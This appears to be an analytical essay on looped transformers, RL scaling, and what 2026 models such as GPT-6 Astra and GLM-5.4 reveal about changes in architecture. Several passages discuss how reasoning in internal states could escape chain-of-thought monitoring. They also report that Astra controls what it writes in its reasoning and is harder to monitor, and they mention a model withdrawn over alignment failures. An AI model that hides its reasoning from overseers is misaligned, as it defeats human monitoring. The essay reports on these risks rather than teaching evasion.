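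Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token, so a mixture of experts, which activates only some of its parameters, needs less compute to generate answers during training. DeepSeek's recipe generated 512 answers per step, and if each is 10,000 tokens long, a step produces about 5 million tokens. Generating them takes about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP for a model with 30 billion parameters that are all active, and a tenth of that if only 3 billion are active. The real saving is smaller, because a mixture of experts is usually weaker than an ordinary model with the same total number of parameters, and because chips often wait for data from memory while they generate text.

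A cheaper design lets the developer run more RL on the same budget. How much this helps depends on how close the model already is to the ceiling of Khatri and colleagues' curve. People would probably credit RL for the improvement, since the answers got better during RL.

Reducing the computation in attention matters more as the chain of thought grows. A chain 30 times as long needs about 900 times as much computation with standard attention, but only 30 times as much with linear attention. Qwen3-Next mixes the two, which removes about three quarters of the quadratic computation. However, linear attention is weaker at retrieval, and a model working through a long chain of thought has to find its own earlier results. The saving is worthwhile only if the remaining full-attention layers are good enough at this.

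Recurrent depth, by contrast, increases the computation needed for each token generated during RL. If a model runs all its layers four times, each token takes about four times as much arithmetic as it would without the loop. Looping would have to shorten the chains of thought, or raise the share of successful attempts, by enough to offset the extra computation.

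## What do the 2026 flagship models with recurrent depth show?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. It writes shorter chains of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and scores higher on nearly every test for which OpenAI published both results. A useful loop could explain both changes, but so could a larger network or better training, and OpenAI has released no experiment that separates these causes. The Chinese developer Z.ai, also called Zhipu, has said more about the loop in GLM-5.4, its November 2026 flagship, but has published few results.

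### What OpenAI has confirmed

The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* (2026) reported shortly before Astra's release that the model uses a loop. According to the essay *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, The Information likened OpenAI's approach to a looped design that Geiping and colleagues published in 2025, and reported that OpenAI was limiting the technique to keep the chain of thought readable. The report alarmed AI safety researchers because developers monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and reasoning in a network's internal states is much harder to read.

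OpenAI's documents don't describe the design. The release page, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" and doesn't mention a change of architecture. The training section of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes reinforcement learning only in general terms. Elsewhere the card mentions "any architectural changes", but this doesn't establish whether the model has a loop.

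Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future…*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues accused The Information of causing undue alarm. In Kahn's paraphrase, they said OpenAI had limited its use of the looped design to keep the model's reasoning legible, which amounts to admitting that there is a loop. Pachocki also promised more details of the architecture later.

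Kahn adds that looped transformers can match ordinary ones with 50–90% less computing power. This claim is hard to reconcile with the controlled tests in the previous section, where loops saved memory and sometimes training time, but little or no arithmetic. Raschka reports that the developers of Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs its layers twice, found that more than two passes slowed training a lot and brought barely any gain.

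### What a factor of two allows

In OpenAI's most specific public statement, Pachocki wrote that the computation depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4" (post quoted in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*). Depth here is the number of operations that have to run one after another before the next token appears. It grows roughly with the number of layer runs, so a layer that runs three times counts three times.

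OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth, but if it was 120 layers, Pachocki's statement allows anything from 60 to 240 layer runs per token. Astra could have 60 layers that all run three times, totaling 180 runs, or 80 layers of which the middle 40 run four times, totaling 200. It could also be an ordinary 200-layer transformer with no loop. The statement rules out a design such as 80 layers that run ten times each. The essay's guess of three or four loops is speculation.

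The relevant comparison for explaining Astra's improvement is with Sol, not GPT-4. If Sol counts as one of the current frontier models, its depth in this example is also between 60 and 240. Astra could therefore be no deeper than Sol, or up to four times as deep.

The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected that the number of loops could be a "dial" that OpenAI has set low for now and could easily turn up. Whether this would work depends on how the model was trained. Ouro, the small looped model described earlier, got much worse when it ran more loops than it had trained with. But Geiping and colleagues' 3.5-billion-parameter model trained with about 32 loops on average and could use 64. A published count of serial steps would answer part of the question. Redwood Research proposes a measure that anyone can calculate from a model's architecture, training recipe and intended settings, even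 before training.

### How large the jump was

The most quoted evidence for a leap is Astra's score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, compared with 7.8% for Sol. The test consists of small puzzle games whose rules the model has to discover by playing. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, which runs the test, confirms Astra's score. But the two models were tested with different harnesses, the software that connects a model to the games and controls what it can remember. With ARC Prize's standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%.

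OpenAI had complained about the official harness in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). After every action, the harness discarded Sol's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth of the output tokens.

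OpenAI estimates that Sol would have scored about 30% with the harness that gave Astra 99.9%, according to a chart note quoted by a commenter in the Hacker News thread *GPT-6 Astra*, opened by kibae. The fairer comparisons are therefore about 8% for Sol against 63% for Astra without OpenAI's memory features, and about 30% against 99.9% with them. Astra's improvement is very large in both cases, but by this estimate Sol's score would also rise from about 8% to about 30% without any change to its weights, training data or architecture.

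On other tests, the gap between the models ranges from very large to almost nothing. The ARC-AGI-3 row shows scores with ARC Prize's harness, and the other figures come from OpenAI's release page:

| Test | Subject | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Unfamiliar puzzle games | 7.8% | 62.7% |
| Terminal-Bench Science | Scientific work on a computer | 22.4% | 64.6% |
| SRE-Bench | Working out what a program does without its source code | 55.9% | 88.0% |
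| AutomationBench | Professional tasks | 18.1% | 41.4% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| DeepSWE | Software engineering | 72.7% | 74.1% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 94.6% | 96.0% |
| LifeSciBench | Life sciences | 59.9% | 60.3% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A mixture of tests | 60.9 | 61.2 |

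The small gap on GPQA means little because Sol had already answered nearly all the questions correctly, so Astra had almost no room to improve. That doesn't explain the small gaps on DeepSWE and LifeSciBench, where both models still fail a quarter or more of the tasks. The gap also varies between tests of the same subject. Astra leads by 20 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and by 1.4 on DeepSWE, though both measure coding.

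If the gains came mainly from extra depth improving reasoning in general, we might expect to see them in most difficult tasks. The uneven pattern looks more like the result of training on particular kinds of task. This is only weak evidence against the loop being the main cause, since looping might help some tasks far more than others. In the controlled tests, loops helped more with using information in the prompt than with recalling facts.

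Anthropic's models improved by nearly as much at about the same time. OpenAI's tables show that Claude Fable 5 scored 21.4% on Terminal-Bench Science and its successor, Fable 5.1, scored 52.6%. On AutomationBench, the score rose from 17.4% to 31.4%. Fable 5.1 also scores higher than Astra on the Artificial Analysis index, at 65.7 against 61.2. If Fable 5.1 doesn't use a loop, gains of this size are possible without one.

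Anthropic and Google appear to have said nothing publicly about whether their flagship models use recurrent depth. A commenter on *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* recalls speculation in the spring of 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos model was looped, but offers no evidence.

### What else may have changed

Comparing Astra with Sol can't isolate the effect of a loop, because OpenAI changed other things too. On its release page, OpenAI names pretraining among the big bets behind Astra but doesn't give the model size, number of training tokens or amount of compute, or say whether Astra has a new base model. A loop wouldn't prove that the base model is new, since Z.ai added one to a model it had already trained.

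OpenAI also changed the corpus. According to its system card, it tried to make the model better aligned through changes ranging from the composition of the pretraining data to the grading of answers in RL. OpenAI doesn't say what else it changed in the corpus.

There is more evidence of new RL tasks. OpenAI describes "targeted training for professional environments". Raschka (*GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, 2026) points to reports that OpenAI bought tens of thousands of Macs for RL, which would let many copies of a model practise with real desktop software at once. Such training could explain much of the gain on AutomationBench and ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of finding items on a screen, where the score rose from 76.9% to 92.7%. It is a less obvious explanation for the gains in mathematics.

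The models may also have used different amounts of inference compute. OpenAI reports each model's best score at any level of reasoning effort, so the two scores in a table row may come from answers of different lengths. But Astra doesn't seem to have scored higher just by working longer. OpenAI estimates from simulations that Astra takes about 40 minutes per OSWorld 2.0 task and Sol about 75.

### Do shorter chains of thought point to a loop?

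Astra often writes less before it answers. In one set of system card tests, it used fewer reasoning tokens than Sol at every matched reasoning budget. Some people took this as a sign that a loop had moved part of the reasoning from the text into the network.

Raschka thinks the inference is unreliable. Running layers again adds computation before the next token, as any layer does, and doesn't suppress the chain of thought. A model that does more work per token may need fewer intermediate steps, but a larger ordinary model would have the same advantage, which he illustrates by comparing GPT-5.6 Luna with the larger GPT-5.6 Sol. He calls the loop "a tiny architectural tweak" and doesn't think it should be the main reason for excitement about Astra.

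The best evidence for the opposing view comes from tests in which Astra couldn't write a chain of thought. The UK AI Security Institute required models to answer competition mathematics problems immediately, then estimated the problem length, in minutes of human work, at which each model's success rate fell to 50%. The result was 3.6 minutes for Sol and 30.9 minutes for Astra. Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) quotes Greenblatt as writing, "It looks like it can solve hard competition math problems entirely in its head."

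Extra depth should help with exactly this kind of test, because a model that can't write anything down has only its layers in which to take sequential steps. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* cites experiments on open models in which the time doubled with every 1.3-fold increase in the number of layers. Applying that rule to the two models gives

log₂(30.9 / 3.6) ≈ 3.1 doublings, and 1.3^3.1 ≈ 2.3

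Astra would then need to be about 2.3 times as deep as Sol. This is consistent with Pachocki's statement, so depth alone could explain the whole gain.

The essay says, though, that a repeated layer probably adds less than a new one, and it gives the figure of 1.3 with low confidence. The institute also warns that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate its result.

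Astra is much better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, for instance by reasoning in alternating upper and lower case when asked. According to the system card, this ability grew especially during RL and rose together with the ability to solve problems without a chain of thought. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes aren't responsible for the increase. Astra is also harder to monitor, which OpenAI's Tomek Korbak attributes to smarter models rather than the architecture, according to Gizmodo.

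OpenAI's staff know the design, but they have a reason to defend it and haven't published the data behind their confidence. Their statements are about control and monitoring, so they don't rule out that a loop helped Astra solve problems without writing out its reasoning. Raschka is right that short chains of thought are weak evidence of a loop, because too many other changes would shorten them. The jump on problems solved without a chain of thought is more suggestive, but a bigger network or better training could also explain it.

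### The experiment that would settle it

To measure the loop's contribution, OpenAI would have to train Astra again without the loop, keeping the corpus, RL tasks, graders and harness the same. It would need more than one comparison model, because removing the loop also removes computation. Comparing Astra with a network that has the same stored layers but runs each once would show the combined effect of the loop and its extra computation. Comparing it with an ordinary network trained with the same amount of compute would show whether the loop is a better use of that compute than more layers or more text.

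OpenAI would also need to test every version before and after RL. Suppose a loop raises the base model's success rate on a hard problem from one in 10,000 attempts to one in 100. The base model's average score would barely change, but RL would have far more correct answers to reinforce, so most of the loop's benefit would appear only after RL.

Whether a looped model beats an ordinary one can depend on the measure. *Looped Transformers as Optimizers* (2026) compared a looped model, OperLoop, with an ordinary model that had about twice as many parameters and used similar training compute. OperLoop was slightly worse at predicting text and at choosing between given answers, but slightly better when the models had to write out their answers, leading by an average of 1.69 percentage points at one size and 1.04 at the other.

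Running Astra with fewer loops wouldn't be a fair test of what the loop adds, though it would take much less compute than retraining the model. The later layers were trained on a state that had gone through the full number of loops, so they might fail on one that hasn't. The drop in accuracy would then exaggerate the loop's contribution.

### A loop added to an existing model

In a smaller comparison of this kind, Z.ai found that looped models trained from scratch did worse than ordinary transformers at equal compute, according to the Russian report *Z.ai представила ИИ-модель GLM-5.4* (2026). This agrees with Schwethelm and colleagues. Z.ai therefore made GLM-5.4 by taking GLM-5, an already trained model with 750 billion parameters, and training it further to run 28 of its layers twice. The second pass refines the results of the first.

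In a controlled comparison on a 30-billion-parameter model, this method gave a noticeable improvement and added about 10% to total training. For GLM-5.4, Z.ai reports the largest gains in mathematics, scientific reasoning and work with long texts. If the result holds up, a developer can add recurrent depth without a new pretraining run. But the accounts of the announcement omit the size of the gain in the controlled comparison and whether the ordinary model also received the extra 10% of training, which might have improved it without a loop.

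GLM-5.4 itself is harder to judge because Z.ai released it without full benchmark tables. Z.ai says it is comparable to models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters, which looping alone is unlikely to explain. Under the scaling law from Schwethelm and colleagues, running a layer twice is equivalent to giving it about 1.38 (2^0.46) times as many parameters. Even if the loop included all of GLM-5's parameters, they would be equivalent to about 1.03 trillion, or 1.5 trillion if repeated layers were as good as new ones. The law comes from much smaller models trained from scratch, so it may not fit GLM-5.4 well, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that other improvements contributed.

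Inc. Russia reports that Z.ai also optimised the model's memory use and sparse attention, a grade 2 change. Z.ai says the new model is better at programming in general and can work with images, which suggests further changes in training.

According to Inc. Russia, GLM-5.4 used 10–14% fewer reasoning tokens on some benchmarks because part of the computation had moved into the loop. This saving probably doesn't offset the computation added by the second pass. With 10–14% fewer tokens, a model can use 11–16% more computation per token before the total per answer rises. If all layers take about the same computation, 28 extra layer runs would stay within that limit only in a network of at least about 170 to 250 layers. Outsiders' guesses for frontier models are closer to 100. At that depth, the loop would be worth the extra computation only if it improved the answers.

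Recurrent depth also doesn't always make the reasoning shorter. Z.ai says that GLM-5.4 sometimes spends too long rechecking a problem and correcting its own conclusions. Its researchers are studying how to give hard problems more loops than easy ones. They also plan a much larger model, with both more parameters and deeper computation, so comparing it with GLM-5.4 won't isolate the effect of the loop either.

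## What do researchers predict, and on what arguments?

Outsiders can't retrain Astra without its loop, so the debate about where the next gains will come from relies heavily on the judgement of people who have built such systems, many of whom have money at stake. Executives at Anthropic and OpenAI say that present methods are working, while several of the researchers who disagree have founded companies to try something else. Some of their 2025 predictions can now be checked.

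### The case for scaling present methods

In early 2025, Epoch AI argued that reinforcement learning (RL) could take language models beyond human level, while imitating human text probably could not. It reasoned that RL had already worked in games such as Go, and that language models added the broad knowledge earlier RL systems lacked. Epoch expected the gains mainly in "pure reasoning tasks", where the training corpus contains much of the relevant knowledge and answers are easy to check. It gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2027 an AI could prove or disprove arbitrary mathematical statements within 30 days more reliably than any individual mathematician. It expected agents that could reliably operate a computer to come significantly later.

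Epoch's mathematical forecast has held up well. With a year to go, it looks cautious given Astra's score of 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, although that score isn't the comparison Epoch described. Epoch was also right that computer use would lag behind, though the lag is shrinking. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in February 2026 that scores on the computer-use test OSWorld had risen from about 15% to between 65% and 70% in 15 months. He still named computer use as one of the things limiting deployment.

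In January 2025, Amodei wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that RL was so early on its scaling curve that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million brought huge gains, and that companies were working quickly towards budgets of hundreds of millions and then billions. RL budgets did grow quickly. Six months later, xAI's own chart showed that Grok 4 used about as much compute for RL as for pretraining. Amodei also thought the period in which several companies could build good reasoning models would soon end. That prediction looks wrong so far, since Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai were all still releasing capable ones in 2026.

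An argument based on low spending no longer holds once spending is high, and Amodei has since made a different one. In *Dario Amodei*, a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that RL now scales as pretraining does, with scores rising linearly with the logarithm of the amount of training across a wide variety of tasks. He traced this view to a document he wrote in 2017, which listed the few things he thought mattered: compute, the amount and breadth of data, training time, a goal that keeps working at any scale, and numerical stability. Architecture matters on that list only insofar as it keeps training stable.

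Anthropic hasn't published the RL curves Amodei described, so outsiders can't check whether the curves stay straight or bend towards a ceiling, as Khatri and colleagues' curves did.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* in April 2026 that the debate about how far text models can go was over, because they would reach artificial general intelligence (AGI). He also promised much better models within the year. Astra came out five months later and apparently has a loop, which is a grade 3 change, so Brockman's confidence in the company's architecture evidently didn't rule out changing it.

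### Learning from experience

David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on Go, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, want developers to use far more RL and far less human text. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that developers have used, or soon will use, most of the human data that could improve a strong model. They also argue that this data doesn't contain new theorems, and that any fixed procedure for making synthetic data will fall behind as the model improves, so the model has to produce its own data by acting and observing the results. Their example is AlphaProof, which started from about a hundred thousand human proofs and generated a hundred million more by working with a formal proof checker.

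Silver and Sutton thought that existing technology, with the right algorithms, was already a strong enough foundation, so they are among those who expect network designs to stay largely the same.

As they expected, RL's share of training has grown since then, and agents now operate computers through the same screens as people. They also expected agents to learn continuously over months or years, and rewards to come from the world, such as a user's resting heart rate or exam results, rather than from human judgement. Neither has happened on any large scale. People still build most of the graders for RL. AlphaProof could generate so many proofs because each one can be checked quickly, whereas it might take months to find out whether a health adviser's advice had worked.

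Sutton has since become more critical. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Sutton* (2025), he called language models a dead end. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), an interview with Sutton and Javed, the co-founder of his new company, Oak Lab, Sutton called synthetic data "a big mistake". Javed argued that a person has to decide which synthetic data is good. To build a drone that navigates by echolocation, for example, you would first need an expert who knew what data to generate. This objection is good for drones but much weaker for mathematics and programming, where one checker can judge millions of examples that no person has read.

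### The case for something new

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, proposes the most radical alternative. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes him as saying, before he left Meta in 2025, that nobody will get to human-level AI "just by scaling LLMs". His Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA) compresses what it observes into an abstract summary that ignores details that don't matter, then predicts how the summary will change instead of predicting the next word or pixel. A robot using one version of JEPA moved objects it had not seen before.

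LeCun could be right about human-level AI but wrong about progress in reasoning over the next few years. His argument is strongest for the physical world, where a model needs to predict the results of its actions. Proofs and programs are already symbolic, so they contain less irrelevant detail to discard. Developers also no longer work "just by scaling", since RL changed the training goal. Although the A in JEPA stands for "architecture", JEPA mostly changes what a model predicts, and Meta built its video version out of transformers.

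Transformer itself finds little hard evidence that scaling will soon stop working.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI), divides recent AI history into an age of research, from 2012 to 2020, and an age of scaling, from 2020 to 2025 (Patel, *Ilya Sutskever*, November 2025). Companies liked scaling because more compute and data reliably produced a better model, which made it a safe investment. But the supply of training text is finite, and he doubts that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models can do. So he expects a return to research, "just with big computers".

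The large gains of 2026 don't refute Sutskever, because he did not say that progress would stall. They would count against him if they came mostly from scaling known methods, but OpenAI and Anthropic haven't disclosed whether they did. The one improvement he discussed in detail is a training method that uses a value function to estimate, partway through an attempt, whether it is going well. A model that spends a thousand steps on a hopeless approach could then learn from that before it reaches a final answer. This would help with credit assignment, but he conceded that RL could achieve the same result without it, only more slowly.

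Two founders blame the architecture. One of them, Sara Hooker of Adaption Labs, told Fortune (2026) that most labs won't quadruple the size of their models each year, "mainly because we're seeing saturation in the architecture". Diminishing returns alone don't show that the architecture is at fault, because a shortage of good text would also limit the gains from larger models.

The other is Jerry Tworek, who was a leading advocate of RL at OpenAI before he left in January 2026 and founded Core Automation. According to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*, the company is developing learning algorithms that go beyond pretraining and RL, and architectures meant to scale better than transformers. Tworek had seen results that OpenAI never published, so his change of direction deserves some weight. But a startup can't outspend OpenAI on RL and has to try something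 else, and the announcement included no results.

### What would fix each complaint?

Critics often say that present models need too much data, stop learning once released, and generalise badly, without distinguishing between these complaints. Each may need a quite different remedy.

The first complaint is certainly true. A person who hears and reads 30,000 words a day will have taken in about 220 million by the age of 20. Llama 3.1 trained on 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, which is about 50,000 times as much. Amodei replied to Patel that people inherit a lot from evolution while a model starts from random weights, so training also has to provide some of what evolution gave people. That can't be the whole explanation, because people also learn to program, which evolution didn't prepare them for.

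No measured change, including Canon layers and six years of better corpora, comes close to closing this gap. If there is a remedy, it is probably a learning algorithm that nobody has published. Amodei guesses that the gap doesn't matter, and for mathematics he may be right, because developers can pay for more attempts. It matters more where each attempt is slow, as in Epoch's example of a robot arm that needs several minutes to put a dish in a dishwasher.

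The second complaint is that the weights stay fixed after release. Patel said that language models do perhaps a seven-out-of-ten job of choosing clips from his transcripts, but that he can't help them improve as he would an employee. Amodei answered that a model can learn from its context, the text it is given, and that a million tokens is equivalent to days or weeks of reading. At 250 words a minute, reading that much takes about 50 hours. Six months on a job would fill far more than a million tokens, and standard attention needs a great deal of computation at such lengths. Amodei considers longer contexts an engineering problem, and a grade 2 change such as sparse attention could help. He also thought there was a good chance that learning on the job would be solved by early 2028.

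The alternative is to keep updating the weights. The host of the Dwarkesh Podcast said in summary that this requires "some new architecture", but Javed told Sequoia Capital that the gap is algorithmic. Updating a whole network on one new example damages what it has already learned, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Javed said that Cursor avoids this by updating its model on a large batch of data from many users. A single user who wants to teach a model something specific can't do that.

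Sutton's proposed solution gives every weight its own learning speed, so that most weights hardly change when a new example arrives, and regularly adds new units with random weights. This is mainly a new training method, but Javed thinks developers would have to train a new base model with it from the beginning. There may already be commercial attempts to have models learn during use. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported speculation in August 2026 that SSI's first model updates its weights while it reads a document, but Sutskever had not commented.

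Sutskever considers the third complaint, weak generalisation, the most fundamental. He compares models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. In his example, another student practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well and has the better career. One of his explanations for weak generalisation is that teams design RL environments with benchmarks in mind, so scores rise faster than usefulness. If so, the problem is in the data, and broader tasks would fix it.

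Amodei expects this. In his account, GPT-1 generalised poorly because it trained on a narrow set of stories, GPT-2 did better because it trained on text from all over the web, and RL training is now broadening in the same way. Yang's physics results support him, but Cheng and colleagues' results are mixed. Architecture can also affect what a model learns from the same text, as it did for retrieval, but nobody has shown that a different design would give a model the second student's judgement.

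### Does RL itself favour recurrence?

There is also an argument that the two forecasts are compatible, because more RL would make a change of architecture more attractive. It starts from one reason transformers won: they can process every token of a pretraining text at the same time, because the whole text is known in advance. A network that passes its internal state from each token to the next has to process them one at a time, which leaves chips idle.

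RL removes part of this advantage because the model has to write answers during training. Each token depends on the ones before it, so even a transformer has to produce a 10,000-token answer one token at a time. Since the steps are already sequential, the model could pass on its internal state along with each token. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂(100,000), or about 17 bits, while a state of 4,000 numbers with 16 bits each can hold 64,000 bits. As RL takes up more of training, recurrence should therefore slow training relatively less and offer the same benefit.

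How much less depends on the numbers. Let s be the share of a transformer's training time spent generating answers, and suppose recurrence makes everything else k times slower. Total training time is then multiplied by

s + k(1 − s)

If k is 10, an invented figure, the factor is 9.6 when generation takes 5% of the time and 5.5 when it takes half. The factor falls below 2 only when generation takes nearly 90% of the time. RL that only matches pretraining would therefore leave most of the penalty in place.

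The share s is also smaller than RL's share of training because, unlike a recurrent network, a transformer can process all the tokens in parallel to compute the weight updates once the answers exist. RL works better from a strong base model, and a design that slows pretraining gives a weaker one for the same money. Pretraining also provides millions of examples of people reasoning in words but none of reasoning in vectors, so a model would have to learn to reason in vectors almost from scratch.

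Developers could avoid much of the slow sequential training by pretraining an ordinary transformer and adding recurrence across tokens only for RL. Z.ai's conversion of GLM-5 shows that a developer can add a loop late, but it used recurrent depth, which repeats layers within one token. Such a model still processes all the tokens of a known text in parallel, so it never had the disadvantage that RL is supposed to remove. The 2026 models are therefore not evidence for this argument.

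Linear attention keeps a running memory, so long answers take less compute to generate, and its updates are simple enough for chips to compute in parallel during pretraining. If reinforcement learning pushes developers towards recurrence to save compute, hybrids that use linear attention, such as Qwen3-Next, are therefore the more likely result, although their weaker retrieval limits how far developers can move towards recurrence.

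### How AI 2027's prediction turned out

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, made the best-known prediction of this kind. In March 2027, a fictional American company gives its model "neuralese recurrence", which sends the internal state from the model's late layers back to its early layers. This lets the model continue a line of thought from token to token without putting it into words. Kokotajlo and colleagues expected leading developers to adopt this by April 2027, partly because techniques would improve and post-training would take up a larger share of training.

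| | *AI 2027* | GPT-6 Astra, as reported | GLM-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | By April 2027 | September 2026 | November 2026 |
| Path of the internal state | From late layers to early layers, across tokens | Through the same layers again, within a token | Through 28 layers twice, within a token |
| Long reasoning without text | Yes | No, depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's | No, one extra pass |

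They correctly predicted that leading developers would soon let models loop their internal states, at a time when no flagship model was known to do so. But their prediction was important because the loops would replace the written chain of thought, which both models still need for long problems. The prediction has so far come true only in a weak form, with four months left.

### Probabilities

Few forecasts estimate how likely a successor to the transformer is. The Metaculus question described earlier, where forecasters gave transformers 98%, and Frankle and Rush's wager both concern 1 January 2027, which is less than a month away.

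Respondents are far more sceptical in surveys about longer periods. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked 475 respondents, many of them academics, whether scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. In the results, published in March 2025, 76% called it unlikely or very unlikely. This is consistent with the 98%, because someone can expect transformers to lead every benchmark next month and also expect AGI to need something else. The respondents also answered before most of the growth in RL, and "current approaches" may or may not include RL.

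Amodei told Patel he was 90% confident that within ten years AI would amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center", and gave roughly even odds that it would take only one to three years. He attributed about half of his remaining doubt to tasks that are hard to verify, such as writing a novel or planning a mission to Mars, and the rest to disruptions such as a war over Taiwan. He didn't mention the architecture as a risk. But his 90% covers any route to that result, including new designs, so he wasn't predicting that AI would keep using the transformer.

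## How fast can capabilities change if the architecture stays the same?

OpenAI's models improved greatly between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025, but their base models hardly changed on the company's own main measure, log-perplexity. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the measure in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Log-perplexity is the average loss per token on held-out text, in this case OpenAI's own code, and lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If the logarithms are natural, 0.91 means the model gives the correct next token a geometric average probability of about 40%.

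GPT-5.2 is close to GPT-4 on Pachocki's graph. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress between the two models came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. This fits the report that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series share one base model. But the graph may understate the improvement, because OpenAI changed its tokenizer with GPT-4o, and a token that covers more text is harder to predict. Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact.

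The base models have improved again since GPT-5.3, and the newest ones score below 0.8. Pachocki says OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. He attributes the 2026 acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, but doesn't say how much of that research was on architecture. The years up to 2025 are therefore the clearer example of fast progress without a better base model.

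### How long each lever takes

The quickest improvements need no training. Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games nearly tripled through changes to the surrounding software alone.

Adding new RL tasks takes longer, because a developer has to build them, check the graders and run the training, but it can do all this on an existing base model. OpenAI released o3 four months after o1. A developer can also add new text to an existing model through extra pretraining, as Cursor did with Composer 2, but replacing the whole corpus means pretraining a new model from scratch.

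A fresh pretraining run takes months. GPT-4's took 90 to 100 days on about 25,000 chips, according to leaked data cited in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Post-training and safety tests follow. Amodei described the same sequence in a 2024 interview, reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline*, and said that much of the difficulty lay in software development and making models run faster.

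A new architecture usually needs all of these steps and some earlier ones. The developer first tests it in small models, where results can be misleading, as they were with Canon layers. The developer then has to adapt its software, which Ouro's developers found difficult when they tried RL. Z.ai's method of adding a loop to a finished model avoids the fresh pretraining run, but nobody has shown that it works for designs that differ more from a standard transformer.

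A shortage of chips can cause further delay. Epoch AI's Josh You told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, and that a pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need at least 200,000 of them. The company also needed chips to serve users and run experiments. Buying more also takes time. Epoch AI's *compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's total compute adds about a year to the time needed to build it.

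These lead times delay a new design's first appearance more than they slow overall progress, because a developer can prepare its next base model while improving the current one. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic completed training runs for three unreleased models between July and October 2026.

### What release dates show

Developers released models often in 2026, but many were cheaper versions of existing flagships. Sullivan (2026) calculated that Anthropic released a leading model every 46 days in the first half of the year and every 26 days from July to late September. OpenAI's interval lengthened from 46 to 51 days, although Sullivan describes its pace as rising too. The time between entirely new flagships hardly changed at either company.

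On one day in September, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and Luna, which brought Astra's advances to faster and cheaper models, and Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, which matched its existing flagship, Fable 5.1, on most tasks and cost about 40% less to run than Opus 5. A company can release a cheaper model even when it holds back the flagship. OpenAI withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra over alignment failures but still released GPT-6.1 Sol, according to thezvi's *AI #188*.

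Version numbers are also a poor guide to what changed. If thezvi reads OpenAI's graph correctly, the base model improved between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3, though the numbering makes the update sound minor. An analyst at the research firm Gartner told Sullivan that companies also time releases to keep customers and impress investors. Finding out whether progress has accelerated requires looking at test results.

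### Has progress accelerated?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) looked for a change in the rate of progress on four measures, including one from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

| Measure | What it covers | Faster progress? |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Many benchmarks combined | Yes |
| METR time horizon | Length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time | Yes |
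| Mathematics index | Several tests, from school competitions to FrontierMath | Yes |
| WeirdML V2 | Writing machine-learning code in five attempts, without tools | No |

Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier results and checked how well each predicted later ones, mainly over the following six months. The curves ranged from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date. For the first three measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved about two to three times as fast as the others.

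Epoch used the logarithm of the time horizon, so a slope two to three times as steep means the doubling time falls to between a third and a half of its previous length. For example, if the horizon had been doubling every nine months, it would now double every three to four and a half months.

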